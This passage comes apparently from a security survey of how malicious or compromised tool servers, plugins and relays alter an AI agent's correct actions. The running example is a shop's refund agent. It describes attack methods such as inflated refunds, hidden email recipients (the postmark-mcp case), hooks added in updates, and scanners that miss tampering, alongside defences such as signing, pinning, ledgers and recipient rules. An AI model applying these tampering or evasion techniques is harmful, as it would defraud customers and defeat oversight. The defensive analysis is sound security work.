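Together, the six scanners miss few malicious tools, largely because they flag so many projects, including about 66% of the harmless ones. At these rates, if ten of the 1,000 tools in a directory were malicious, the scanners would probably find at least eight of them and raise roughly 650 false alarms. Two of the researchers read 200 of the flagged but supposedly harmless tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them.

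These results probably overstate how well the scanners detect output tampering. Each of the 13 behaviours adds something to the requested action, such as a theft or a deletion, and none changes the action itself. One wrong line of arithmetic can make a tool refund ten times the requested amount, without a suspicious connection or access to unrelated files. The line may not look out of place, because the program already has to convert between dollars and cents.

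Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller scanner test on 120 malicious servers, ten for each of their categories. The scanner mcp-scan, which focuses on tool descriptions and the flow of data between tools, detected only four of the 120, all with misleading descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code, detected seven of the ten servers with harmful tool code but only two of the ten with false output. Each of its scans cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes. Mcp-scan has to start a server to inspect it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

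### Tools that change after review

A review before installation covers only one version of a tool. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers' installation settings can include an option to fetch the newest version at every start, so a user who has read the code and found it safe may later run different code. An update made an email tool called postmark-mcp malicious. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) compares MCP with the package directories npm and PyPI, which also began as open collections and introduced stronger signing and publisher checks after attackers had abused them.

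The harmful change may be in a component that the tool uses. Any tool server that installed one of the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 would have acquired code that steals credentials, even though the server's own source had not changed. A reviewer who read only that source would have missed it. Reviewers could also check every component, but that is much more work and covers only the versions installed at the time of the review.

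If another company hosts the tool server, a reviewer can't read its code, and Hu and colleagues note that source-code scanners can't examine it either. The shop can make trial calls, but the operator, or an intruder who has taken over the service, can replace the code afterwards. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) observes that a server can also alter a tool's definition after the user has approved it, and that the MCP client has no built-in way to detect this. The protocol doesn't require a log of tool calls, so the shop may have no record of them. An agent program could save the approved definition and compare it with the current one, but that would not reveal a change made only to the code.

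Third-party code can also run inside the agent program. Many agent programs let plugins attach commands, called hooks, to events such as the start of a session or the moment before a tool call. The agent program runs these commands itself, without involving the model. Some hooks can change a tool's input, so a hook could change a $42.00 refund to $420.00 before the agent program sends the call to the tool server. A server that works correctly would then issue the $420.00 refund.

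*A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studied plugins that were harmless when installed but gained malicious hooks in a later update. Claude Code loaded the new hooks without asking the user to approve them. In 1,000 runs across seven agent programs, the researchers confirmed the full intended effect in 77.0% of runs, ranging from 52.5% on Claude Code to 92.5% on Hermes. The runs began with the plugin installed and the update delivered, so these figures don't estimate how many real users would fall victim.

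A review at installation would have found nothing, because the malicious hooks did not yet exist. Reviewing each update is more likely to catch them, since hooks appear in the plugin's configuration, but three automatic checks together still missed 47.5% of the malicious files.

### Watching the execution

Zhou and colleagues designed MCPShield to examine a tool before, during and after use. Before the agent relies on a server, MCPShield sends it trial calls with invented arguments and uses a language model to check whether the results match the tool's description. During real calls, it restricts the tool to permitted files and network addresses and records what the tool does. Afterwards, it compares recent calls with earlier ones to see whether the tool's behaviour has drifted.

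In tests with six models and 76 malicious servers, agents without MCPShield resisted 10.05% of the attacks on average, and agents with it resisted 95.30%. Against servers that turned malicious after a harmless start, agents with MCPShield resisted an average of 78.5% to 97.5% of attacks, depending on the model. Trial calls detected only 2.4% to 55.0% of these servers, and the later stages detected most of the others. Checking a tool only once, before use, is evidently a weak defence against tools that change.

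MCPShield's false alarm rate varies widely with the model used. By Zhou and colleagues' own figures, it wrongly flagged 2.35% of harmless servers on average with GPT-4o-mini, but 29.41% with Qwen3-235B, a rate that would make it hard to use. These figures support their claim that MCPShield avoids false alarms only for some models.

MCPShield would also have difficulty detecting the altered refund. It marks a call as trusted if every action it records falls within the permitted scope. A refund tool has to contact the e-commerce platform, so a request for $420.00 would go to a permitted address, just as one for $42.00 would. The experiments also assumed that the user runs the server locally, and Zhou and colleagues leave better support for remote servers to future work.

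### Calls that change meaning before they run

A non-malicious tool can also have the wrong effect if its definition changes after the model makes a call but before the server executes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server. A call to create a code repository can include a name without specifying whether the repository should be private. Version 1.4.0 makes it private, but version 1.3.0 makes it public.

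Suppose the model reads the description from 1.4.0 and correctly leaves the field out. While the call waits for a supervisor's approval, an engineer rolls the server back to 1.3.0 because of an unrelated fault. The supervisor approves the call, and the server creates a public repository even though nobody has changed the call. The shop would have the same problem if a new version of its refund tool sent money to store credit instead of the original card whenever a call named no destination.

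Kim and Kang reproduced the failure with a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's Codex. The model called a test tool without naming a recipient, which was safe under the definition it had received. While Codex waited for permission, the researchers changed the default recipient, and the server sent a notification that its list of tools had changed. All 12 waiting calls used the new default recipient.

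Comparing a tool's old and new descriptions would not always reveal a change in its behavior. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database tool, modified a database that its settings marked as read-only, while version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. The relevant description was the same in both versions.

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch, ties each call to the definition the model saw when it formed the call:

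1. The agent program keeps the tool descriptions that it showed the model, with a signed credential that identifies the version of the server behind them.
2. When the model makes a call, the agent program attaches the credential. The model neither sees nor writes it.
3. A gateway sends the call to that version of the server for as long as the version remains in service.
4. Once the operator has fully retired that version, one replacement may take over, provided the agent program recorded it when the model made the call. An analysis of the replacement's source code must also show that this particular call would stay within the effects originally allowed.
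5. Just before the action takes effect, a final check confirms that the right code and configuration are about to perform it.

If no permitted version is available, the call stops and the model has to make a new one.

The researchers compared this with simpler policies, using six calls that were waiting when version 1.4.0 went out of service and only 1.3.0 remained. Three calls explicitly specified a private repository, and three left the field out.

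| Policy | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls with the field left out completed | Unwanted public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Reject the other version for all calls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Accept the other version for all calls | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The test is very small and used a local stand-in for GitHub to record the requests, but it shows the benefit of judging calls individually. Allowing only the original version is equally safe, but it requires three unnecessary repeats of the model's work and the supervisor's approval.

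To judge calls individually, someone must write and review a profile of each tool's relevant source code. Kim and Kang's four profiles handled 29 of 32 official releases without modification and referred the other three to a person. On one machine, attaching the credential took about 0.03 milliseconds and the final check about 0.3. On a larger installation with several servers, the whole process added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls arrived one at a time. With 32 calls in progress at once, the system handled 62.7% as many requests as it did without the protection.

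Formation-consistent dispatch assumes that whoever registered a tool version described it truthfully. If the original refund tool was malicious, the gateway will still deliver the call to it.

### Signing, pinning and admission

Package signing lets an installer check that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. This protects against a tampered download or an impostor who copies the name of a well-known tool. It doesn't protect against a malicious developer, who can sign a malicious tool. Attackers who break into an honest developer's build system, as they did at LiteLLM, may also be able to sign malicious tools with the key stored there.

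Pinning means installing one chosen version of a tool and refusing automatic updates. A strict pin also records the hash of the package, so that nobody can substitute different code under the same version number. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official software image, and it would stop a refund tool from changing after it had been reviewed. The pin has to include the tool's components, and the company has to review and install security fixes itself. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious. For a remote service, a company can pin the address and perhaps the description, but the operator still controls the code.

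Attested admission requires a tool server to present a signed statement before an agent program will use the server. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a version for Enclawed, a commercial agent system made by Metere's employer. The agent program checks the signature against a fixed list of trusted keys and confirms that the signer has the authority to approve servers for data of the required sensitivity. If the statement names internet hosts, the server must be at one of them. The agent program also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses calls to any other tools the server offers.

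In Metere's tests, a language model invented 27,025 distinct tool names to try to get past the list and forged 14,378 statements. The system rejected them all. The large numbers add little evidence of security, because the system accepts only an exact name or a valid signature, and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of tests was more informative because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't tie a genuine statement to the server's address.

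The signed statement includes the server's version number but no hash of its code, so an operator could change the code and keep presenting the same statement. Many servers have no such statement. Google publishes none for its Gmail server, so Enclawed uses its own signed configuration for that connection.

The list of permitted tools limits the damage a server can do through an agent. A shop could allow `refund_payment` and block a tool that changes the shop's bank details. But it has to allow `refund_payment` for the agent to do its job, and Metere states that approving a server does not stop it from misbehaving within its permitted tools. Even if the call arrived with a signed manifest proving that the model's call specified $42.00, the server could verify the signature and then request $420.00. To find out what the customer was paid, the shop needs to read the amount back from the payment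 processor by a route that doesn't pass through the refund tool.

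## Emails: hidden recipients and altered text

The shop's agent also emails the customer about the refund, and a tool server can alter a correct email as easily as a refund. The model's call contains the customer's address, a subject line and the text. The tool server turns the call into a request to the shop's mail service, which builds the message, signs it and delivers it to the customer's mail provider.

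Email keeps the delivery instructions, known as the envelope, separate from the message. For a refund email with a hidden recipient they might look like this:

```
Envelope
  Deliver to:  customer@mail.example
  Deliver to:  stranger@other.example

Message
  From:        support@shop.example
  Reply-To:    support@shop.example
  To:          customer@mail.example
  Subject:     Your refund for order 1042

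  We have refunded $42.00 to your original card.
```

AWS explains that the To, Cc and Bcc lines of a message are for display. The envelope determines who receives the email. Blind copying (Bcc) is an ordinary use of this separation, in which the mail service delivers a copy to an address the other recipients can't see. In the example, the customer can't tell that a stranger also received the email.

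A dishonest tool server could change almost any part of the email:

| Part | Possible change | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Add a hidden copy, or replace the customer's address | A stranger reads the email, or the customer never gets it |
| Reply address | Put a stranger's address in Reply-To | The customer's answer goes to the stranger |
| Link | Point it at an imitation of the shop's website | The customer types a password there |
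| Payment details | Ask the customer to pay return postage into a stranger's account | The customer loses money |
| Attachment | Swap the return label for one with another address | The customer posts the kettle to a stranger |
| Sending | Drop the email and report success | The customer complains again, and the shop may refund twice |

Most of these changes eventually give someone a reason to complain, but a copy sent to a hidden recipient doesn't, because the right email still reaches the right customer. The best-known real case involved a hidden copy.

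### The postmark-mcp incident

Postmark, ActiveCampaign's email service, publishes the code for an MCP server on GitHub so that agents can send email through Postmark. It had not yet released the server on npm, the public directory of JavaScript packages, when someone else uploaded a copy there on 15 September 2025 under the same name, postmark-mcp. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publisher's account maintained 31 other packages. According to Koi Security, the company that discovered the theft, the account belonged to a software engineer in Paris who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

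Fifteen versions of the copy worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put a fixed blind-copy address into the request to Postmark. Postmark then delivered the email to that address too, as it would for any customer who requested a blind copy.

The security company Snyk published the code of version 1.0.18, which appeared on the same day. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) shows that the tool reported success to the agent with a message number, the intended recipient and the subject. All of this was true, but it left out the hidden address. The code also shows that the package's separate tool for sending emails from stored templates had no hidden recipient, so accounts of the package copying "every email" are slightly too broad. The shop's refund emails would not have been copied if it had sent them from a template.

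Koi's automatic monitoring flagged a change in the package's behaviour at version 1.0.16, and its researchers then found the line. They wrote to the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. Koi published its findings on 25 September, and a day later the public vulnerability database OSV listed the package as malware (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). Deleting the package prevented new installations, but copies already installed kept sending out emails. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

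The tool was clean for about two days, and the malicious versions were on npm for about eight. Other tools could be legitimate for months before turning malicious, as Koi warns. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that users commonly set such servers to run the latest version, so even a user who had installed a clean version could have received the added line without doing anything.

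The number of stolen emails is unknown. The Hacker News gives a recorded total of 1,643 downloads, which is not a count of victims. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20% were in active use, giving 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admits that this is guesswork. One organisation may download a package many times, automated systems download packages that nobody uses, and some of the downloads were of clean versions.

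Some reports also get the cause wrong. NopalCyber's *Malicious postmark-mcp npm Package Allows Email Exfiltration via MCP Ecosystem* (2025) states that someone had compromised the publisher's account. Neither Koi nor Postmark supports this. Koi attributes the line to the developer, because the copies went to a domain that seemed to be another of the developer's projects. Postmark describes a malicious actor who created a fake package and used the clean versions to build trust. NopalCyber's notice also states that the package's author deleted it, which is hard to reconcile with a stolen account. Koi wonders whether an honest developer turned malicious, but two days is a short time for that, so Postmark's explanation seems more likely.

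The tool's code added the blind-copy address itself, after the model had finished, and the tool's inputs didn't include a field for blind copies. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* incorrectly reports that the added line told agents to copy the emails. In the notation used earlier, *c* and *c′* were the same, but *e* had an extra recipient. Snyk acknowledges that the attack was in the code and not in a prompt, yet it recommends scanning with mcp-scan, which missed nearly all the malicious servers in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

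### What a mail signature covers

Mail services already sign most business email, so one might expect the signature to reveal a change. The usual standard is DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), also known as RFC 6376, which Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out in full. A domain such as shop.example publishes a public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. Whoever holds the matching private key can sign email for the domain, in three steps:

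1. The signing program hashes the body of the message, including any attachments.
2. It hashes a chosen set of header lines, together with the signature line it is about to add. That line already contains the hash of the body.
3. It signs the second hash with the private key and adds the result to the message.

The receiving mail provider fetches the public key, repeats the calculation and checks the signature. One signature protects both the headers and the body because the second hash includes the first. Before hashing, the program converts the message to a standard format, called a canonical form. One of the two available forms tolerates harmless changes such as extra spaces.

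The signature must cover the From line. Crocker and colleagues strongly advise signers to include the Subject, Date and Reply-To lines as well, and they list To and Cc among the usual choices. A signer can also sign the absence of a line. If the shop never uses Reply-To, for example, it can sign that absence, and anyone who adds the line later will invalidate the signature. Signers can also choose to cover only the first part of the body, but Crocker and colleagues urge them to be extremely wary of this option because an attacker can then append text that, in some mail programs, completely replaces what the reader sees.

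The signature never covers the envelope, whichever headers the sender signs. The designers wanted signatures to survive forwarding and mailing lists, so the core of a signed message remains valid "even if sent on to new recipients". The customer's copy and the stranger's copy of the refund email therefore both have valid signatures. Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang (2025) complain in *DKIM2* that someone can receive a validly signed email with nothing in the signed part to show that the sender meant it for them. Spammers exploit this by getting one message signed and sending it to millions of addresses.

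*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, draft of 1 November 2026) proposes a successor to DKIM in which the signature also records the delivery addresses. The receiving provider compares them with the address it has been asked to deliver to, which would make it much harder for an outsider to redirect a signed email. This check would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the hidden address was already in the request that Postmark received, and a mail service following the draft would sign a copy for that address like any other. To keep blind copies private, the draft also forbids listing a blind-copy address in anyone else's copy, so the customer's email would still not show the hidden address.

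A more basic limit of DKIM is that the signature is often added too late to protect what the model wrote. The standard lets a domain's owner delegate signing, so the shop can have its mail service sign for it. Suppose the model writes a link to the shop's returns page, and the tool server replaces it with a link to an imitation. The mail service receives the altered email, signs it with the shop's key and sends it. The customer's provider finds that the hashes match and the signature is valid, because nobody has changed the email since it was signed. The signature may help the false link reach the customer, because providers are more likely to deliver signed mail from a domain with a good reputation.

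DKIM is working as designed here. Crocker and colleagues state that a valid signature establishes only that the covered content hasn't changed since signing, and that DKIM is not meant as strong proof of who wrote a message or what it contained.

### Checks that would have worked

A check can catch the tool server's changes if it runs after the tool or locks the email's content before the tool receives it. Each of the following checks would detect some changes and miss others.

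| What the tool server does | Recipient rule at the mail service | Sending log compared with the agent's record | Signature made before the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a hidden recipient | Blocks it, unless the rule allows the address | Reveals it after sending | Misses it |
| Alters the text, a link, the reply address or an attachment | Misses it | Reveals it only if the log includes the content | Breaks the signature |
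| Never sends the email | Misses it | Reveals it | Misses it |

Of these measures, only a recipient rule would have stopped the postmark-mcp copies from being sent. AWS lets a company restrict the To, Cc and Bcc addresses that a user of the AWS mail service can send to. The restriction applies only to certain sending operations, so the company has to block the others. Cloudflare's *Configure send bindings* describes a similar setting that limits a program to one address or a list of approved addresses. In both cases, the mail service applies the rule to the request it receives, including anything the tool has added. The tool's credentials must not allow it to change the rule.

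Nylas, which provides email connections for software, recommends putting the list of approved addresses in the company's own code. The code checks every To, Cc and Bcc address and refuses the whole request if any address is not on the list. This works just as well if that code makes the final request to the mail service. But if the shop ran the check in its agent program before handing the email to postmark-mcp, the check would find only the customer's address and approve the email.

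The shop would also have trouble writing the list, because a support agent writes to new customers every day. Nylas suggests that most agents need to reach only one or two domains, which may be true of an agent that emails colleagues. The shop could instead run a small gateway between the tool and the mail service. The gateway would look up the customer's address for order 1042 and refuse any other recipient. That would take more work, and the gateway would need its own access to the shop's orders. A rule about recipients would still let through a false link sent to the right customer.

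Comparing the mail service's log with the agent program's own record can reveal a hidden recipient without a list of addresses to look for. The agent program records one email to one customer, but the log shows deliveries to two addresses. Koi, Postmark and Snyk advised users to search their logs, but Koi and Snyk could name the address to look for only because Koi had found it. A routine comparison would have exposed the copy after the first email, whatever the address was. The shop has to get the log directly from the mail service, not through the tool. It also needs every delivery event for each message, because a single event may name only one of several recipients.

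The comparison happens after the email is sent, so it limits the number of stolen emails but doesn't prevent the first. It detects altered text only if the mail service keeps the text or a hash of it. The log also doesn't show whether the customer saw the email, which may have gone to a spam folder.

To protect the text, the agent program could write the complete email and sign it before passing it to the tool. DKIM allows this, since any part of the sender's mail system may sign, including the program used to write the email. If the tool then changed the link to the returns page, the customer's email provider would find an invalid signature. The tool and the mail service would have to send the signed email unchanged, which rules out some common features. For example, the postmark-mcp code turned on Postmark's tracking of opened emails and clicked links, which mail services generally do by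 adding an image and rewriting the links.

A dishonest tool could also discard the signed email, write another and have the mail service sign that one. To prevent this, the shop would have to withdraw the mail service's permission to sign for its domain. Even then the false email might arrive, because under the standard, providers should treat a message with a broken signature like one with no signature. Senders can use a related standard, DMARC, to ask providers to reject such messages, as Gondwana and colleagues mention. Signing early doesn't protect against hidden recipients, so the shop would still need a recipient rule or a log comparison.

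None of these checks would detect a link that a relay had changed before the agent program received the call, because the agent program would record and sign the false link as its own. To detect that change, the shop would need a signature from the model provider, which could work like a DKIM signature.

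## Database writes: wrong rows and altered values

The agent's remaining task is to mark order 1042 as refunded in the shop's database. Other programs will rely on this record, including the shop's accounts and the agent itself when the customer next writes. The tool server turns the model's call into a command in SQL, the language that most business databases use:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'refunded', refund_cents = 4200
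WHERE order_id = 1042;
```

Changing 4200 makes the value wrong, while changing 1042 puts the right value in the wrong row. Deleting the last line would make the command mark every order in the table as refunded. An attacker could also add a second command, or drop this one and report that it succeeded.

### From the tool server to the replicas

The tool server passes the command to a database driver, a library that puts it into the format the database accepts. Many companies also run a connection proxy, which keeps a few connections to the database open and shares them among many programs. The database may then run triggers, stored programs that start automatically when a table changes. It then copies the change to its replicas, other servers that answer read requests or take over if the main one fails.

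| Component | What it could do to the refund record if compromised | What the tool server would see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool server | Anything its database account allows, such as recording $420.00, marking order 1024 or changing a second order | The true result, which it can misreport to the agent |
| Driver | The same, because every command passes through it | Whatever result the driver returns |
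| Connection proxy | Rewrite, add or drop commands | A reply that the proxy can also rewrite |
| Stored trigger | Change the amount, skip the row or write to other rows | Usually an ordinary success, but a count of zero if the trigger skips the row |
| Replica | Show readers a different amount while the main record stays correct | Nothing, unless it reads from that replica |

The proxy resembles a relay between the agent and the model. If the driver's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, TLS doesn't protect the command while the proxy handles it.

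Triggers are less obvious, because they change the write inside the database. According to the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a trigger can run before a row changes and return a different row, which the database then stores. If the trigger returns nothing, the database skips the row. Companies use triggers for routine jobs such as filling in the time of the last change. A malicious trigger could multiply one customer's refunds by ten, whichever program sent the command, and a reviewer who read the tool server's code would not see it. Installing a trigger requires a permission that a refund tool doesn't need, so the shop can withhold that permission from the tool's account.

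Many replicas run slightly behind the main database, so they can show outdated values even when nobody has tampered with them. An agent that checks a replica a second after the write may find order 1042 still marked unrefunded.

### The nearest real case

No one appears to have publicly reported a case of an agent's database write being altered after the model had decided correctly. The database attacks that Hu and colleagues built for MalTool insert or delete records in the agent's own memory, knowledge base or credentials, and ran only on synthetic databases.

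The closest known case involves ordinary programs rather than AI agents. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, describes libraries published in 2023 and 2024 on NuGet, a public directory for Microsoft's .NET platform, and downloaded 9,488 times in total. Most of them help programs use SQL Server, PostgreSQL or SQLite. They do this properly, but contain about 20 malicious lines among thousands of working ones. After a set date, the earliest being 8 August 2027, each database query has roughly a one-in-five chance of crashing the program.

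The database libraries don't alter any values. Another of the malicious packages, Sharp7Extend, comes closer to output tampering, though it communicates with industrial controllers rather than databases. According to Pandya, it causes random crashes from the outset, but its writes work normally for 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts. After that, about 80% of them appear to succeed but never reach the controller, so a machine may keep running at its old setting. A short test might reveal the crashes but would miss the lost writes.

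An agent can also damage a database without any tampering. *MATRA* (2026), a study of the risks of the agent program OpenClaw, models a booking company whose agent misunderstands the business rules and cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. The database would look the same if the model had written a correct command and a proxy had altered it. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need a record of the model's original command.

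### Transactions, permissions and constraints

A transaction groups several writes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, a refund may require both marking the order as refunded and adding a line to the accounts table. If the program crashes between the two writes, the database undoes the first. This would limit the damage from the crashing libraries. But if a driver changes 4200 to 42000 in both writes, the transaction completes normally and both records contain the same wrong amount.

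Permissions don't help here either. The tool server's account has to be able to record refunds, and checking the account doesn't show whether the amount in the model's output was $42.00 or $420.00.

Constraints are rules that the database checks on every write, so they apply to whatever the tool server, driver or proxy finally sends. A well-chosen constraint can stop some tampering. For example, a rule that a refund can't exceed the price paid would reject $420.00 for a $42.00 kettle. But it would still accept $4.20, or a $42.00 refund on the wrong order, 1024, if that customer had spent at least that much.

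The rule is harder to enforce if the shop allows partial refunds and stores them in a separate table, because the database must then add up several rows and compare the total with the order. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) explain that most databases enforce unique keys, links between tables and rules about a single row, but leave nearly everything else to the programs that use them. A driver or proxy can then break such a rule after the program has checked it. A trigger can run the check inside the database, but two refunds that arrive together may both pass because neither check includes the other refund yet. Kalumin and Deshpande built a PostgreSQL extension that safely handles several such rules, including limits on how many records may belong to one item, and it ran up to 2.41 times as fast as the better of the existing methods that gave correct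 results.

Their other reason for putting rules in the database is that agents increasingly write their own SQL. They asked two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, to write commands for six situations, each governed by a rule that the database itself didn't enforce. When the models weren't told the rules, they included no check in 60 attempts. When the prompt listed the rules, the models added a condition to the command in 40 of 60 attempts, so that a forbidden write would change zero rows and raise no error, and they included no check in four.

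These are the models' own mistakes, but they make tampering harder to recognise. If a malicious trigger skips the refund row, the database also reports zero rows changed. The tool server should therefore treat an unexpected zero as a failure, even though the count doesn't show whether an attacker, a rule or a mistyped order number caused it.

### Ledger tables

Some databases can make later changes to a record detectable. According to Microsoft's *ledger overview*, SQL Server 2022 and later versions, and the company's Azure SQL services, offer ledger tables, which work as follows:

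1. When a transaction changes rows, the database hashes them and combines the hashes, level by level, into a single hash for the transaction. This arrangement is a Merkle tree.
2. It combines the hashes of many transactions in the same way to form a block.
3. It hashes each block together with the hash of the block before it, so the latest hash depends on everything recorded earlier.
4. It saves the latest hash, called a digest, outside the database.

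A toy hash over three refunds shows the effect. Each row's hash is 31 times the previous hash, plus the order number and the amount in cents, reduced to its remainder after division by 997. The first row uses 0 as the previous hash. The first row's hash is 546, so the second row's sum is 31 × 546 + 1042 + 4200 = 22,168, which gives a hash of 234.

| Row | Hash with $42.00 in row 2 | Hash with $420.00 in row 2 |
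|---|---|---|
| 1. Order 1040, $15.00 | 546 | 546 |
| 2. Order 1042 | 234 | 148 |
| 3. Order 1043, $27.50 | 80 | 405 |

Suppose the tool server correctly records $42.00, and the shop saves the final hash, 80, in a separate place. A month later, a dishonest administrator changes row 2 to $420.00. When the shop recalculates the chain, it gets 405 instead of 80. The administrator can replace the hashes in the database with 148 and 405 to match the new amount, but can't change the saved 80. With the toy hash, the administrator could easily find other false rows that still lead to 80. SHA-256, the hash function that Microsoft uses, makes that infeasible.

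If the tool server originally wrote $420.00, the hashes are 148 and 405 from the start. The shop saves 405, and every later check of the ledger succeeds even though the amount is false.

The digests therefore have to be stored out of the attacker's reach. Microsoft's *ledger digest management* describes uploading them automatically every 30 seconds, if anything has changed, to storage that can forbid overwriting. If the database has replicas in other regions, the upload waits until they have received the data, so that a digest never refers to records that a failure might erase. Someone who controls the machine could presumably still alter a new row and its hashes before a digest first covers them, without leaving a mismatch.

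A ledger also doesn't prevent changes. Microsoft acknowledges that someone in control of the machine can edit the database files directly, and promises only that verification will reveal it. The shop has to run that verification. In *Why ledger verification is non-negotiable*, a January 2026 post on Microsoft's own blog, Vanhove wrote that many customers set up ledger tables and then never verify them.

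Ledger tables are still useful for investigating a tampered write. An updatable ledger table keeps the earlier version of every row that someone changes or deletes, and an append-only table blocks changes and deletions. If a $42.00 refund now appears as $420.00, the first recorded version shows when the error arose. A first version of $420.00 means it arose before or during the write, while $42.00 means a later command changed the amount. The ledger also records extra writes, but not writes that the driver dropped.

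### Signing each record

To detect a value that was wrong on arrival, the shop needs a proof made before the write began. The agent program could sign the record before passing it to the tool server, and the database could store the signature beside the data:

```json
{"table": "orders", "order": "1042", "version": 7,
 "status": "refunded", "amount": 4200, "currency": "USD",
 "signature": "..."}
```

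Any program that later reads the row, such as the accounts program, checks the signature with the agent program's public key. The check fails if the tool server, driver, proxy, a trigger or a replica has changed the amount. It also fails if someone copies the record to order 1024, because the signature covers the order number. The reader must also reject unsigned rows, or an attacker could avoid the check by removing the signature. The agent program and the reader must put the values in the same canonical form before signing or checking them, because a database may return a date or a decimal number in a different format from the one it received.

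The private key must stay out of the write path. If the tool server held it, the server could change the amount and then sign the result, and a malicious administrator could do the same with a key stored in the database. The agent program can hold the key or use a separate signing service, and should sign the call before any plugin's hooks can change it. A program that reads the row should get the public key from somewhere other than the database, where an attacker could replace the key and the signatures together. As with a signed email, the signature doesn't reveal a change that a relay made before signing.

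The version number prevents the tool server from passing off an old record as the current one. Suppose version 6 of the record for order 1042 says "paid", and version 7 says "refunded, $42.00". After the refund, the tool server puts back a saved copy of version 6. Its signature is genuine because the agent program signed it. Without a version check, when the customer complains again, the agent finds a paid order with no refund and may send another $42.00.

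To detect that a signed row has been replaced with an older version, the reader must know the current version number from another source. The number in the row isn't enough, because the old row has a valid old number. The agent program could keep a list of orders and their latest versions in storage that the tool server and the database administrator can't change. The list would also reveal that a signed row was missing, which a signature can't do.

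Signing works better for a refund than for some other writes. For a command such as "reduce the kettle stock by one", the database calculates the new total, so the agent program can't sign the final value without first reading the old one and making sure it doesn't change before the write.

### Clark and Wilson's model

Authorised accounts were writing plausible but false data long before AI agents existed. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that military security concentrated on who could read information, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. They proposed two main protections, both drawn from ordinary business practice.

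The first is the well-formed transaction, which means users can change important data only through approved procedures that keep it consistent. Double-entry bookkeeping is the classic example, because every change to one account requires a matching change to another. In the formal model, the protected records are "constrained data items" and the approved procedures are "transformation procedures". The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Each procedure must write enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what happened. It must also either turn outside input into valid data or reject it.

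For the shop, this would mean removing the tool server's general permission to change the orders table and letting it run only a procedure such as `record_refund`. The procedure would check that the order exists, the customer has paid and the refund doesn't exceed the price. It would then update the order and the accounts together. A compromised driver could no longer use the server's database account to mark every order as refunded with one command, but it could still use the procedure to record a refund of $24.00, which would pass all the checks.

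The second protection is separation of duty. Clark and Wilson pointed out that a computer usually can't observe the outside world, so it can't check directly whether a record matches reality. A business instead divides the work among several people. One employee orders goods, another records their arrival and another approves the payment, so a false entry by one of them conflicts with the others' records. Clark and Wilson's most basic rule is that anyone who can create or certify a procedure must not be allowed to run it on real data.

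In the shop, the agent program could submit the decision to refund $42.00, and a separate program with its own account could submit the amount the payment processor reports. The database would mark the order as refunded only if both submissions had the same order number and amount. An engineer who could edit `record_refund` or install triggers would not have an account that can record refunds.

Clark and Wilson recognised that separation of duty fails if the people involved conspire. Between programs, it can fail without a conspiracy. If both of the shop's programs send their reports through the same connection proxy, whoever controls the proxy can make the two amounts agree.

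## Refunds and payments: changed amounts and payees

The shop can correct a wrong row in its own database, but it may never recover money that went to the wrong person. Payment companies dealt with false amounts and payees long before AI agents existed, and some of their rules stop a tampered refund no matter what program requested it.

### From the refund tool to the customer's bank

The refund tool finds the payment for order 1042 and sends a refund request through the e-commerce platform to the payment processor. The processor sends the refund through the card network to the bank that issued the customer's card. The customer receives the $42.00 well after the processor accepts the refund. Stripe, a widely used processor, tells shops that the money usually takes five to ten business days to appear.

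Five details of the request matter most:

| Detail | Correct value | Possible change | What the processor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payment | The payment for order 1042 | The payment for order 1024 | Whether the payment exists and has money left to refund |
| Amount | 4200 | 42000 | Whether it exceeds what is left |
| Currency | US dollars | Another currency | Whether it matches the original payment |
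| Payee | The original card | Another card or bank account | Whether the money returns to the original card |
| Idempotency key | One key for this refund | A new key | Whether the key has arrived before |

The currency determines what the amount means. Processors express amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so 4200 is $42.00 in US dollars but ¥4,200 in Japanese yen, which has no cents. Adyen, another large processor, requires a refund to be in the same currency as the original payment.

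An idempotency key is a unique string that the sender attaches to a request so that repeating it is safe. If a shop's refund tool loses its connection before confirmation arrives and tries again with the same key, Stripe returns its first response instead of issuing a second refund.

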